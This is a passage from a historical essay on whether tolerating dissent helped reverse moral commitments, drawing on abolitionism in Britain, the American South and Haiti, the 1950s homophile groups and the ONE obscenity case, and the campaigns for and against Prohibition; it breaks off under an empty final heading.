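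Neither change of government had much to do with slavery. Brown argues that the abolitionists contributed by being there throughout. An antislavery lobby worked in Britain from 1787 to 1838, and although it lost most of the time, it could act when Parliament became friendlier. This is very close to Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it makes legal toleration look important, since a lobby that has to keep moving its office and hiding its members can hardly last fifty years.

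But the British public also had an unusually easy choice. Most people who signed a petition owned no slaves and knew nobody who did. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for or against slavery, and they sign the petition, as would be expected. A man who signed the same petition in Alabama might have lost his livelihood.

### The American South before and after 1831

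Benjamin Lundy, a Quaker, started an antislavery newspaper, the *Genius of Universal Emancipation*, in Ohio in 1821. He later published it in Tennessee and Baltimore (American Antiquarian Society, *New to AAS*, 2025), so for most of the 1820s it came out where slavery was legal. In 1827 Lundy counted about 130 antislavery societies in the United States.

Writers usually place 106 of the antislavery societies in the slave states and 24 in the free ones, and Shmoop's *Abolitionists Trivia* gives a ratio of at least four to one. The split is less certain than these figures suggest, because Adams (1908), in *The Neglected Period of Anti-Slavery in America (1808-1831)*, reports 106 as the number Lundy listed by state, does not call it a Southern total, and says that Lundy knew of others he could not list. She still has no doubt that the South led antislavery work in these years. Maryland's society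 had 500 members in 1827. North Carolina's had about 2,000 in 1826, or perhaps nearly 3,000, while New York's never had more than 400.

These were moderate people. In 1830 the North Carolina society published an address calling slavery "radically evil", but it wanted to free children born in the future once they reached a certain age, and thought the freed people should settle elsewhere. Their moderation didn't always protect them. A slave trader beat Lundy in a Baltimore street in 1827, and the judge thought Lundy had deserved it. In 1830 a Baltimore court jailed Lundy's young partner, William Lloyd Garrison, for libel.

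Southern states began suppressing antislavery writing before Garrison was famous enough to provoke them. Adams quotes an 1827 South Carolina pamphlet warning that the state would act the instant Congress expressed even an opinion on slavery. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an *Appeal* warning that slaves would take their freedom by force if whites did not grant it. Copies reached Charleston, Savannah, New Orleans and Norfolk, according to Macmillan's *The Beginnings of the Antislavery Movement*. Georgia and North Carolina soon passed laws against such writings.

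In August 1831, Nat Turner led an uprising of enslaved people in Virginia that killed more than fifty whites. The following January, the Virginia House of Delegates spent two weeks debating whether to end slavery. Thomas Jefferson's grandson proposed that the state take the children born to enslaved mothers from 1840 on and eventually send them out of Virginia. Delegates attacked slavery in open session, and Richmond newspapers printed their speeches. The House then voted 73 to 58 against declaring that the state should act.

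After that, tolerance for dissent shrank quickly. The North Carolina society held its last meeting in 1834. In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society, which Garrison and others had founded in 1833, mailed many thousands of newspapers and tracts to prominent Southerners. A crowd in Charleston broke into the post office and burned them. The postmaster general let Southern postmasters hold back such mail, and they continued to do so even after Congress outlawed it. By 1837 the country had 1,300 local antislavery societies, all in the North, according to Macmillan's *Organizing against Slavery*.

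Public opinion also seems to have hardened. In an April 1830 notice reproduced by the Nat Turner Project, Lundy's paper still described every section of the Union as acknowledging that slavery was an evil. In 1837, Senator John Calhoun of South Carolina called slavery "a positive good".

### Would free speech have ended slavery in the South?

The North left critics of slavery mostly free and gave slavery up, while the South silenced them and kept it. This looks like strong support for the claim, but the Northern states had begun to abolish slavery long before the 1830s and had much less of it. The shares below are Adams's, from the 1790 census.

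| State | Enslaved share of population, 1790 | First general emancipation law |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.86% | 1780 |
| Connecticut | 1.16% | 1784 |
| Rhode Island | 1.38% | 1784 |
| New Jersey | 6.20% | 1804 |
| New York | 6.27% | 1799 |
| Tennessee | 9.55% | none before the Civil War |
| South Carolina | 43% | none before the Civil War |

Northern states with more slaves waited longer to pass abolition laws. (The first three shares are slightly too low for this comparison because those states had already passed theirs.) Cotton then increased the South's economic stake in slavery. American growers produced 150,000 bales in 1814 and 4 million in 1860, according to Shmoop's *Abolitionists Statistics*.

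The economic stake also affected who could speak. Adams's detailed account of antislavery work in the South covers Delaware, Maryland, the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Tennessee and North Carolina, but no state further south. South Carolina, where slaves were more than half the population by 1820, had little organised dissent left to suppress in 1835. So the suppression may have been another effect of the wealth invested in slavery, more than a cause of slavery's survival.

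Southern critics who did speak out generally lost. Virginia's delegates heard the arguments against slavery and voted them down. Kentucky's emancipationists campaigned openly for seats in a constitutional convention in 1849 and won almost none. In Delaware, neither free speech nor a small stake in slavery was enough to end it. The enslaved share of the population had fallen to 5.75 per cent by 1810, lower than New York's in 1790, and the state had long had an abolition society. But a bill for gradual emancipation failed there by one vote in 1847, and slavery remained legal until the Thirteenth Amendment ended it in 1865.

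Suppression probably made a difference. Most white Southern families owned no slaves, and the slaveholders' leaders acted as if those families might listen to a critic. In 1857 Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, published a book in New York arguing that slavery impoverished such families. In 1860 a North Carolina court sentenced a minister, Daniel Worth, to a year in prison for circulating it. Other Southern critics had already left. Angelina and Sarah Grimké moved from Charleston to Philadelphia and became leading abolitionist speakers, and many Quakers went from North Carolina to Indiana.

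By 1832 the South was probably unlikely to abolish slavery on its own, and suppressing critics made that much less likely. The Deep South had hardly any chance of voting slavery out, whoever was allowed to speak. In Virginia or Kentucky, another thirty years of open argument might have produced a gradual, grudging emancipation, but this is a guess. Instead, slavery ended through a civil war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers. This history therefore supports the weaker claim that toleration makes reversals less violent better than the strict claim that reversals require it.

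### How silencing abolitionists won them friends

Northern abolitionists were also unpopular. Shmoop counts 165 incidents of mob violence against them in Northern cities between 1833 and 1838. Respectable citizens often led the mobs, and local officials often did nothing. But no Northern state made it a crime to oppose slavery, and the attacks gave other whites a reason to worry about their own rights.

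Gerrit Smith, a rich New York landowner, stayed out of the abolitionist movement until October 1835, when he watched a mob break up an antislavery convention at Utica. He invited the delegates to finish their meeting at his home, then joined the movement and funded much of it. Salmon Chase, a lawyer in Cincinnati, became involved after a mob wrecked an abolitionist press there in 1836. As a politician, he helped build the antislavery parties of the 1840s and 1850s.

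Congress made a similar mistake in May 1836, when the House of Representatives adopted the *gag rule*, under which it set aside every petition about slavery without printing or discussing it. Former president John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, attacked the rule session after session as a violation of the right to petition. Abolitionists replied with more petitions, sending nearly 500,000 signatures between 1835 and 1838, according to Macmillan's *Evangelical Abolitionism*. The House dropped the rule in December 1844.

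Elijah Lovejoy, a minister and newspaper editor, moved from the slave state of Missouri to Alton, Illinois, after his neighbours turned against him. Mobs in Alton destroyed his presses. On 7 November 1837 he was guarding a new one when another mob shot him dead. Protest meetings followed across the North, and the killing of a white man over a printing press drew the attention of people who had little interest in abolition.

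The movement did grow. *1006 Anti-Slavery Societies nationally*, from The Liberator Files, records that Garrison's newspaper, *The Liberator*, reported a list of 1,006 societies from the national society's fourth annual report. The 607 that gave figures had 55,790 members. According to Macmillan, the number of local societies rose from 200 in 1835 to 2,000 in 1840. Persecution doesn't explain all of this growth, since travelling lecturers and religious revivals were also bringing in recruits, but the mobs fairly clearly brought in Smith and Chase.

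The South used harsher methods, and they produced no comparable backlash there. The crowd that burned the mail in Charleston faced no newspapers or lawyers who could take the other side. Partial suppression seems to have been the worst policy for slavery's defenders, because it created victims and left witnesses free to talk about them. Southern repression might well have worked if critics in the North had not been free to speak.

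### The revolts that nobody tolerated

The critics discussed so far were mostly free people, but slaves had the best reason to reject slavery. Brown stresses in the podcast that rebellion and escape were also forms of antislavery, and describes how masters mutilated slaves to prevent both. A slave who organised a meeting against slavery was not exercising a tolerated freedom in any of the senses this argument depends on.

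In August 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, where they made up about nine-tenths of the population. In 1793 the French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax declared slavery abolished there, largely because he needed the rebels to fight for France against Spain and Britain, and the government in Paris extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to Saint-Domingue and restored slavery elsewhere in the French Caribbean. His army lost in Saint-Domingue, and the victors founded Haiti in 1804.

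The strict claim, that no moral commitment is reversed unless its critics are tolerated, is false. Sonthonax had written against slavery in Paris, where people could do so openly, but he freed the slaves after two years of a revolt that neither he nor any French critic had started. The planters never changed their minds, but Haiti changed its law, its institutions and its dominant opinion without them.

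Haiti's rebels succeeded because they were a large majority and because France was at war and in the middle of its own revolution. Brown calls their revolution very unusual, and most other revolts in the Americas ended in massacre. Mill makes an exception for a persecuted party that is too strong to put down, which covers Haiti but not a small group of slaves on a Virginia farm.

In Jamaica, untolerated rebels and tolerated campaigners influenced each other. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, planned a strike for wages after Christmas 1831. He and others had followed the British debates over slavery in newspapers, and many slaves believed that the king had already freed them. The strike grew into a rising of perhaps 60,000 people. The rebels killed fourteen whites. The authorities executed more than 300 slaves, including Sharpe, and white colonists wrecked the chapels of missionaries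 whom they blamed for the revolt.

Some of those missionaries sailed to Britain and told the public what they had seen. Parliament set up inquiries in 1832, and officials had to consider how many more risings the colonies could survive. The abolition act passed twenty months after Sharpe's rising. It might have passed without him, given the Reform Act and the petitions, though probably not so soon. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement* reports that slave revolts and renewed debate in Britain and the United States had also coincided in the 1810s and 1820s.

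This makes MacAskill's choice of hero look rather selective. Crooked Timber complains that he singles out Lay and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian revolution for most of its course, or John Brown and Lincoln. The complaint is fair as history, though Lay, unlike Louverture, argued with slaveholders who could safely have gone on owning slaves.

### Was abolition going to happen anyway?

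Critics mattered less to abolition if slavery was already in economic decline. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, and that the new industrialists then no longer needed slavery. In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and abolition followed British economic interests. On this view, the committee of 1787 argued for a change that was coming anyway.

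Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the decline had not happened. The West Indies had a larger share of British overseas trade just before 1807 than in the early 1770s, and new colonies offered more land for sugar. By abolishing the slave trade, Britain damaged a thriving business. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

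Brown agrees with Drescher on the main point and knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it no longer paid. He does not dismiss economics altogether. Barbados, for example, had become less profitable, and some interests there resisted emancipation less than others. He also thinks historians still need to explain why abolition and industrialisation coincided in Britain. But the crude version of Williams's argument now has few defenders.

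How far abolition depended on the campaign is uncertain. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes Ezra Klein's interview with MacAskill, who calls abolition "at least arguably" significantly contingent. In *What We Owe the Future*, he asks whether it resembled electricity, which somebody was bound to use once the idea existed, or neckties, which much of the world adopted by accident. He admits the question is hard to answer because abolition spread in a single wave, leaving no independent cases to compare.

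On the podcast, Brown called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he denies only that they were inevitable and says he is not claiming they were highly contingent. He also says there that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, which seems hard to reconcile with Haiti.

He thinks it was very unlikely that anyone would organise against slavery in general, because people had known for centuries that it was cruel and had found ways to live with it. Once a permanent lobby existed, some kind of victory became, in his view, much more likely. If so, the early critics were the hardest to replace, and Mill worried too little about losing them. A lost opinion may well be rediscovered, as Mill said, but the opinion that slavery is unnatural had been available since Roman times without producing a movement.

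Toleration therefore mattered most in Pennsylvania between about 1730 and 1776, where a handful of people could keep criticising their neighbours over slavery. Even there, toleration was not enough without the American Revolution. Brown thinks a shared silence protected slavery within the British Empire until the political elite had a reason to quarrel. Without that quarrel, even critics who were completely free to speak might have gone on being ignored.

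### Why arguments were not enough

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s, after his religious conversion. He published his attack on the trade some thirty years later, in 1788. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with his story. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes that his horror at the trade came only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

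Anderson's explanation is that power biases moral judgment. People who profit from an arrangement and can enforce it rarely have to take its victims' complaints seriously, and white abolitionists who relied on moral argument alone persuaded few of those who profited from slavery. She thinks that correcting the bias takes *contention*, which means practical resistance such as petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts. She also thinks the victims must take part, since well-meaning allies have their own biases. The British abolitionists seem to be an example, since Brown says that none of them really asked the slaves what they wanted.

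If, as she argues, the powerful listen only when they can no longer enforce their wishes, then a government that lets critics speak but ignores them has conceded very little. Sharpe got the government's attention by stopping work. But the petitions and boycotts in Britain were also contention, and they were possible on that scale because they were legal.

One objection to Anderson's argument is that it draws a general rule from one history, and abolition had several causes at once. The rule would also put animals at a disadvantage, since they can't take part in a campaign. But *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) does offer a way to test whether a change is progress without assuming the answer, by looking at how the change came about. If people reduced their biases or learned from trying a new way of living, there is some reason to trust the result.

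Emancipation was an experiment of this second kind, and people disagreed about its result. Planters had predicted that free workers would not keep the sugar estates going, and Brown thinks they were largely right. Many freed Jamaicans left the estates to farm for themselves, and sugar output fell, which the planters took as proof that freedom had failed. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States shaped what freedom came to mean by contesting the terms on which they worked. For a family growing its own food in the Jamaican hills, the fall in sugar exports was not a failure, and after 1838 its members could at least say so without risking a whipping.

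## What did gay rights groups of the 1950s keep alive?

Most people who campaigned for gay rights in the 1950s did not dare to sign their own names, which Northern abolitionists could do even though they risked meeting a mob. They called themselves *homophiles* because the word drew less attention to sex. A German psychoanalyst had coined it in 1924 from the Greek for "love". Their groups were small, poor and careful, and younger activists displaced them around 1970. They lost for most of two decades, so if critics can do useful work while they are losing, these groups ought to show it.

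### Berlin, Zurich and Amsterdam

The German doctor Magnus Hirschfeld founded the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee in Berlin in 1897. It campaigned against Paragraph 175, which made sex between men a crime, and in 1929 a committee of the German parliament voted to repeal the law. The full parliament never acted on the vote. In May 1933, Nazi students and stormtroopers looted Hirschfeld's institute and burned its library. The new government shut down the gay organisations and magazines, widened Paragraph 175, and sent thousands of men to concentration camps.

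In Zurich, a lesbian group and a gay men's club started a small magazine in January 1932. The police watched and arrested one of its editors, Anna Vock, but the magazine kept appearing. From 1942, Swiss law allowed sex between adult men. By around that time, the magazine had stopped serving lesbian readers and taken the name *Der Kreis* ("The Circle"). According to the Norwegian archive Skeivt arkiv's article "Der Kreis", it was the only queer periodical published in Europe during the Second World War. It had readers in Norway, and in 1954 it devoted a whole issue to Scandinavia.

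Historians only partly support the idea that Swiss toleration saved what German persecution had destroyed, and that the post-war groups grew from *Der Kreis*. Rupp (2023), in *The European Origins of Transnational Organizing*, studied the International Committee for Sexual Equality, which Dutch activists set up in Amsterdam in 1951 to link the national groups. She writes that the people around *Der Kreis* played an active role in the committee, but she traces it back to Hirschfeld through the Netherlands. Dutch sympathisers had founded their own version of his organisation in 1911. The German occupation ended it in 1940, and after the war former members started the club that became the COC, which had about 3,000 members by 1958. A Belgian group took the COC as its model.

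The Dutch history site Bevrijding Intercultureel identifies a second local origin, the magazine *Levensrecht*, which dates from 1940. Minto's *Toward an Intimate Atlantic* (2016) also looks for the origins of post-war activism in pre-war reform movements and other transatlantic contacts. *Der Kreis* seems to have given the Dutch contacts and an encouraging example, but they could probably have started again without it.

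This fits Mill's remark that persecution fails when it is short. Five years of occupation ended the Dutch organisation, but enough members survived to rebuild it. Twelve years of Nazi rule did more damage in Germany, and West Germany kept the Nazi version of Paragraph 175 until 1969. Foreigners did some of the arguing that Germans had once done themselves. Rupp reports that after a British government committee recommended decriminalisation in 1957, the committee in Amsterdam bought a thousand copies of the British report in German translation, meaning to send them to members of the German parliament and other prominent people.

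### The American groups

The German movement also had a short-lived American offshoot. Henry Gerber, who had come across it as a soldier in the occupied Rhineland, founded a Society for Human Rights in Chicago in 1924. The police arrested him the following year, and he lost his job at the post office. Around 1930, a lover who had known one of the members told the story to a young Californian named Harry Hay as a warning.

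In November 1950 Hay and a few friends founded the Mattachine Society in Los Angeles, naming it after masked French performers who could mock the powerful. Hay was a Communist, and he copied the party's secret cells and anonymous leadership. The society grew after police arrested one of the founders, Dale Jennings, in 1952 for allegedly soliciting an undercover officer. Jennings told the court that he was homosexual but had not done what the officer claimed, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. By May 1953 the founders estimated their California membership at more than 2,000. But many newer members distrusted secrecy and Communists, and the founders resigned that month. The new leaders avoided confrontation, and membership fell.

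Some Mattachine members who wanted to argue more openly had already started a magazine, *ONE*, in January 1953. The legal scholar Carlos Ball, in *Obscenity, Morality, and the First Amendment*, gives its paid circulation as 2,000 by that July, and it never rose above 5,000. Most subscribers paid extra for a sealed envelope with no return address. Staff used pen names for safety and to make their numbers look larger. Men sometimes wrote as women because few women sent anything in. The magazine often printed readers' letters with only a town, a state, and an "m" or an "f".

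In 1955 four lesbian couples in San Francisco formed the Daughters of Bilitis, at first to have somewhere to meet other than a bar. The following year they began publishing *The Ladder*. Editors, writers and their friends paid for such magazines with their own money, and readers passed copies from hand to hand, according to Freedom Forum's *Amid AIDS Crisis, LGBTQ Press Won Key First Amendment Battle*.

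Frank Kameny was less cautious. He was an astronomer with the Army Map Service until the government dismissed him in 1957 for being gay. Losing his job removed his best reason for keeping quiet. He sued and lost, then wrote his own appeal to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in 1961. That year he co-founded an independent Mattachine Society in Washington, and in 1965 he and nine others picketed the White House.

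### What the law let them do

The groups were legal. *ONE*'s founders registered a non-profit corporation in California, and no law made it a crime to believe that homosexuality was acceptable. But most members broke the law in their private lives, because every state punished sodomy until Illinois repealed its law in 1961. Police entrapped men in parks and raided bars. In 1953 President Eisenhower listed "sexual perversion" as a ground for dismissing federal employees, and over the next sixteen months, Ball writes, the government dismissed about forty people a month for it.

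Homophiles could not rely on liberals either. The American Civil Liberties Union refused to help *ONE* in court because it was a gay magazine. In principle, the magazine had the same freedom of the press as any other, but nobody knew how far this would protect it, because the Post Office could refuse to carry obscene matter, and courts had long treated immoral ideas about sex as obscene in themselves.

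### The October 1954 issue

The Post Office first held up *ONE* in August 1953, over an issue with the cover line "Homosexual Marriage?". Officials in Washington took three weeks to decide that it was not obscene. The editors announced this on their next cover and asked their unpaid lawyer, Eric Julber, to check everything in advance.

When readers complained that the magazine had become too tame, Julber explained his rules in the October 1954 issue, under the cover line "You Can't Print It!" A story could say that John was the narrator's friend for a year, but not that they made love one night. Characters could not hold hands or rub knees. He thought the magazine could be a little freer about women because people disapproved less of lesbians.

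Otto Olesen, the postmaster of Los Angeles, refused to mail about 600 copies of this issue. His department objected to three things in it. The first was a short story, "Sappho Remembered", in which a young woman turns down her boyfriend's proposal to stay with an older woman, and the two women press their knees together in a car. The second was a comic poem about British lords and public lavatories, which ended by advising readers to keep out of the lavatories. The third was an advertisement for *Der Kreis*, another gay magazine, which officials considered obscene.

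*ONE* sued and lost. The trial judge also rejected the idea of recognising homosexuals as a segment of the people with special privileges, although Julber does not seem to have suggested it. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *One, Incorporated v. Olesen* (1957), described the case as "a prosaic and every day matter" of running the post office. The judges acknowledged that morals change but said they had to apply "today's moral dictionary", by which they found the story obscene. As Ball points out, it contained no explicit sex. The judges objected that the heroine chose a woman over a normal marriage.

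This reasoning would have made it almost impossible to challenge the majority's moral view by mail, because any magazine that offended current morals would have counted as obscene. The judges treated most people's disapproval of homosexuality as a reason to stop anyone from arguing with them, which is close to what Mill complained of.

On 13 January 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this judgment in *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* (1958). It did so in one sentence, without hearing argument, and gave no reason except a reference to *Roth v. United States*, decided the previous June. In *Roth*, the justices ruled against Roth, a New York publisher, but held that sex and obscenity are different things, and that material is obscene only if its dominant theme, taken as a whole, appeals to the average person's prurient interest. Ball calls the decision on *ONE* unanimous, though the justices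 may have been divided in private.

The justices probably ruled for *ONE* without sharing its opinions. They ruled for two nudist magazines on the same day, and Ball argues that American courts were then gradually removing public morality from obscenity law, for reasons that had little to do with homosexuality. A year later, in a case about a film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the justices said that the Constitution protects the opinion that adultery may sometimes be proper. Gay Americans got the freedom to publish long before they had much public sympathy because a general rule happened to cover them, and a court that protected only the dissenters it found promising would probably not have protected *ONE*.

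One of the editors of *ONE* wrote that the magazine "no longer asks for the right to be heard". In 1962 the court extended the protection to magazines of nearly naked male models, which reached far more people than *ONE* and by 1965 were selling more than 750,000 copies a month. In an article described in Legal History Blog's *Briker, "The Right to Be Heard"* (2020), Greg Briker argues that growing gay consciousness alone cannot explain the movement's change from near invisibility to open protest, and that obscenity law played a part.

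The ruling had limits, though. In 1963 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a couple who ran a pen-pal club through which gay men exchanged nude photographs, so using the mail to publish arguments was safer than using it to meet people. Ball notes that the Supreme Court never cited the ruling in its later gay rights decisions. But judges did apply the same general principle in the 1970s, when universities tried to ban gay student groups and generally lost.

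### How the psychiatrists changed their minds

In 1966 *Time* magazine called homosexuality "a pernicious sickness", and the American Psychiatric Association officially classified it as a mental disorder. Employers and judges could cite this diagnosis against gay people who had never seen a psychiatrist. The evidence for it was poor because psychiatrists had mostly studied patients and prisoners.

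The psychologist Evelyn Hooker wanted to study gay men who were neither psychiatric patients nor prisoners, and the Mattachine Society helped her find them. In a study published in 1957, she gave personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, then asked three experts to tell from the results which men were gay. They did no better than chance. Without an organisation that its members trusted, Hooker would have had great difficulty finding gay volunteers, because each of them had to admit to a crime.

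Many homophiles still accepted the diagnosis of homosexuality as an illness, or at least deferred to the doctors, and some groups invited psychiatrists who thought them ill to lecture at their meetings. Kameny, a scientist, thought that psychiatrists should have to prove their claim. In 1965 he persuaded the Washington Mattachine Society to declare that, without valid evidence to the contrary, homosexuality was not a sickness. Other homophiles disliked this declaration. Kameny's argument later won, but at first only a minority of homophiles accepted it.

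In 1970 and 1971, activists disrupted the association's annual meetings. At the 1972 meeting, Kameny spoke on a panel with Barbara Gittings, a former editor of *The Ladder*, and a gay psychiatrist who wore a mask and a wig because he feared for his career. In February 1973, activists took Hooker's study and other research to the committee responsible for the list of disorders. The association's trustees removed homosexuality from the list that December, and 58 per cent of members voting in a referendum upheld the decision.

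This is the best evidence that the groups kept something alive. They had helped produce the research, Kameny had worked out the argument years earlier, and he and Gittings were still there to use both. As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, there would not have been time to start from nothing in 1970. But the psychiatrists might not have listened without the disruptions, which came largely from a newer and ruder movement.

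### Did Stonewall make them irrelevant?

On 28 June 1969, police raided the Stonewall Inn, a gay bar in New York, and the customers fought back, starting riots that lasted several nights. According to the historian John D'Emilio, the country had fewer than fifty gay organisations before the riots and more than 800 by 1973. Many of the new activists considered the older homophile groups timid and wanted a revolution, not acceptance by respectable society. The national federation of homophile groups broke up after a bitter conference in 1970. On this evidence, the old groups accomplished little in nearly twenty years, and the movement succeeded once it got rid of them.

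*ONE*, however carefully edited, would not have produced 800 organisations in four years. The young people who founded them had learned more from the civil rights, student and antiwar movements than from the homophiles. Some useful ideas also came from outside the homophile groups. Reithmayr (2025) traces the lasting idea of a "gay community" in San Francisco activism to José Sarria, a drag performer who ran for city supervisor in 1961. His appeal owed more to the bars than to the polite discussion groups.

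The Stonewall riot had a lasting effect partly because existing gay rights groups followed it up. In July 1969 the New York Mattachine Society and the Daughters of Bilitis called meetings and a rally, and the Gay Liberation Front grew partly out of these. That November, Craig Rodwell, who had been active in Mattachine, persuaded a regional conference of homophile groups to replace its yearly picket in Philadelphia with a march in New York on the anniversary of the riot. The organisers raised money from homophile groups and from the customer mailing list of Rodwell's bookshop. The march became the annual Pride parade. Gay and transgender people had resisted the police in San Francisco in 1966 and protested against a raid in Los Angeles in 1967, but few people elsewhere remembered these events. The sociologists Elizabeth Armstrong and Suzanna Crage have argued that Stonewall became famous because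 activists in New York had the desire and the means to commemorate it.

After *The Ladder* closed in 1972, its last editor, Barbara Grier, helped start a lesbian publishing house, which used the magazine's old mailing list to announce its first book.

Historians have also become wary of contrasting conservative homophiles with radical liberationists. The American Historical Association panel description *Comparative and Transnational Perspectives on the History of Gay and Lesbian Organizing* calls this contrast too simple. Hay's original Mattachine was fairly radical, and Kameny picketed the White House four years before Stonewall.

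A stronger reason to doubt the homophiles' importance is that some early reforms needed little help from them. Illinois repealed its sodomy law as part of a general revision of its criminal code, which followed a model drawn up by legal experts. England's main lobby for reform consisted mostly of heterosexuals, and Rupp notes that it would not join the international committee because it did not want to be taken for an organisation of homosexuals. Parliament changed the law in 1967. Sympathetic experts could therefore bring about decriminalisation, but the change in psychiatry and the rise of open gay politics depended much more on people willing to speak for themselves.

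### What the FBI could find out

The Federal Bureau of Investigation began systematically collecting information on gay people in 1937. From 1951 it had a formal "sex deviates" programme, which passed names to government employers, according to Rainbow History Project's *Hoover's FBI*. In *Hoover's war on gays*, Charles (2015) estimates that the file came to more than 330,000 pages before the FBI destroyed it in the late 1970s.

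Agents got much of this from informants, many of whom meant no harm. In History News Network's *The FBI's Long, Horrible War on Gays*, a prominent Mattachine member gave the FBI the membership lists to prove that the society was not subversive, and the FBI passed his information to the Justice Department for possible prosecutions. *ONE*'s editor, Irma Wolf, revealed the names behind the pseudonyms, probably thinking this would protect the magazine. Jennings's brother-in-law, who printed the magazine, also talked.

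Pen names did not protect the leaders for long. Within a few months of the first issue, the FBI had identified *ONE*'s staff and written to their employers, calling them deviants and security risks, according to JSTOR Daily's *ONE*. The magazine kept publishing. Box Turtle Bulletin's *ONE Magazine versus the U.S. Post Office* reports that the FBI decided the magazine was not worth the trouble and left it to postal officials. The editors' names were of little use to the government because publishing was legal and the editors did not work for it. Kameny's former colleagues in the civil service had no such protection. Under this partial toleration, the movement had plenty of arguments, but very few people could safely make them in public.

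Readers were safer because there were so many of them. To identify one, an investigator had to trace an envelope or find a landlord willing to talk, and nobody could do that for everyone who bought a magazine. When investigators did identify a reader, the consequences could be terrible. In 1960 Massachusetts police, working with postal inspectors, searched the home of the literary critic Newton Arvin and found pictures of men. He named friends, and his college forced him to retire. On New Year's Day 1965, San Francisco police had to surround a building to photograph more than 600 people arriving at a gay fundraising ball.

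In 1962 William Scarberry, who claimed to be a disenchanted member of Kameny's group in Washington, offered to help the FBI. He tried to get the group's membership list but failed. Some members worked for the government, and the list's exposure could have ended their careers and perhaps the group. The Supreme Court had stopped Alabama in 1958 from demanding a civil rights group's list, but that ruling would not have stopped an informant from copying one.

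## Does protecting dissent help bad causes as much as good ones?

The ruling that let *ONE* use the mail would also have protected a magazine calling for longer prison terms for gay men. If toleration helps unpopular critics overturn a moral commitment, it presumably does so whether or not they are right. Organised minorities in the United States used much the same freedoms first to bring in alcohol prohibition and then to end it. Schrad (2007) complains that most histories bias their explanations by studying only one of these two changes.

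### How the drys won

The first Anti-Saloon League was formed at Oberlin, Ohio, on 24 May 1893, and the national league on 18 December 1895, according to Westerville Public Library's *Anti-Saloon League Is Formed*. Opponents of alcohol, known as "drys", had campaigned for most of the century, but their Prohibition Party had never won more than a small fraction of the vote. The League ignored every issue except drink and would support a candidate of either major party. According to the historian David Kyvig in *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979), it saw that a fairly small group of voters could decide an election wherever the parties were evenly matched. This gave even politicians who drank a reason to vote dry.

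Dighe reports in *Reversal of Fortune* that $2,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller kept the League running in 1894. Rockefeller gave it about $350,000 between 1900 and 1919, but by the end of that period its annual budget was around $2.5 million, and well over 90 per cent of its donations were under $100. The League announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment in 1913, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. Congress approved the amendment in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919.

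The drys may no longer have been a minority by then, since voters in many states had already approved statewide bans. But when Ohio's voters rejected the national amendment in a referendum, the Supreme Court ruled that their vote had no effect.

The drys also benefited from wartime intolerance. Their main organised opponents were brewers, many with German names, who had financed a German-American association that campaigned for Germany's side. After the United States entered the war, few people would listen to the brewers' arguments about liberty. William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, suggested a more respectable opposition group in the spring of 1918, but his friends put it off because President Wilson had asked war workers to stay out of politics. They founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment on 12 November, the day after the armistice, and the amendment was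 ratified within ten weeks.

### Keeping repeal alive

Nobody had ever removed an amendment from the Constitution. The brewers gave up, and even the lawyer who had argued their case in the Supreme Court conceded that Prohibition was permanent. In October 1919 Stayton wrote to six hundred friends, and about half answered. An heir to a bridge-building fortune sent $10,000, and Stayton put in $1,000 a month for five years. By 1926 the association claimed 726,000 members. Kyvig doubts this figure because dues were a dollar a year and the association had collected only about $800,000 in five years. Some candidates publicly rejected its endorsement.

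Many of the people who later led the campaign had once supported Prohibition. Henry Joy, a retired car manufacturer, had given money to the Anti-Saloon League. He turned against the ban as he watched agents enforce it near his home on the Canadian border, where one of them shot a duck hunter who had not heard an order to stop. The industrialist Pierre du Pont had also approved of the amendment. At Stayton's suggestion, he asked the federal prohibition commissioner and his own factory managers how it was working. The commissioner replied that the whole country was dry except Detroit, but du Pont believed his managers, who reported bootlegging and worsening conditions. Stayton had needed only a few people to keep the organisation and its argument going through the bad years.

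Du Pont helped reorganise the association in 1928 along the lines of his companies. It then spent about $450,000 a year. Kyvig estimates that the association's income over six years roughly equalled the League's budget for one year at its height. More careful lists showed that membership peaked at 550,000 in 1932.

Pauline Sabin, a Republican fundraiser, had also welcomed the ban at first. She decided to organise against it after hearing the president of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union tell Congress, "I represent the women of America!" On 28 May 1929 she and 23 other women launched the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in Chicago. It claimed 100,000 members within a year, 300,000 by April 1931 and 1.5 million by December 1933, though Kyvig thinks these numbers are somewhat exaggerated. One of its officers said that the famous names on its list had reassured women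 who wanted to join but had not dared: "They are no longer afraid to come into the open and declare themselves." Kuran's theory of preference falsification would predict this effect.

In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had helped write the Prohibition amendment, said it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Three years later Texas voted for repeal by a majority of 114,000, according to Time's *Humming Bird to Mars*.

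### The lobbies and the Depression

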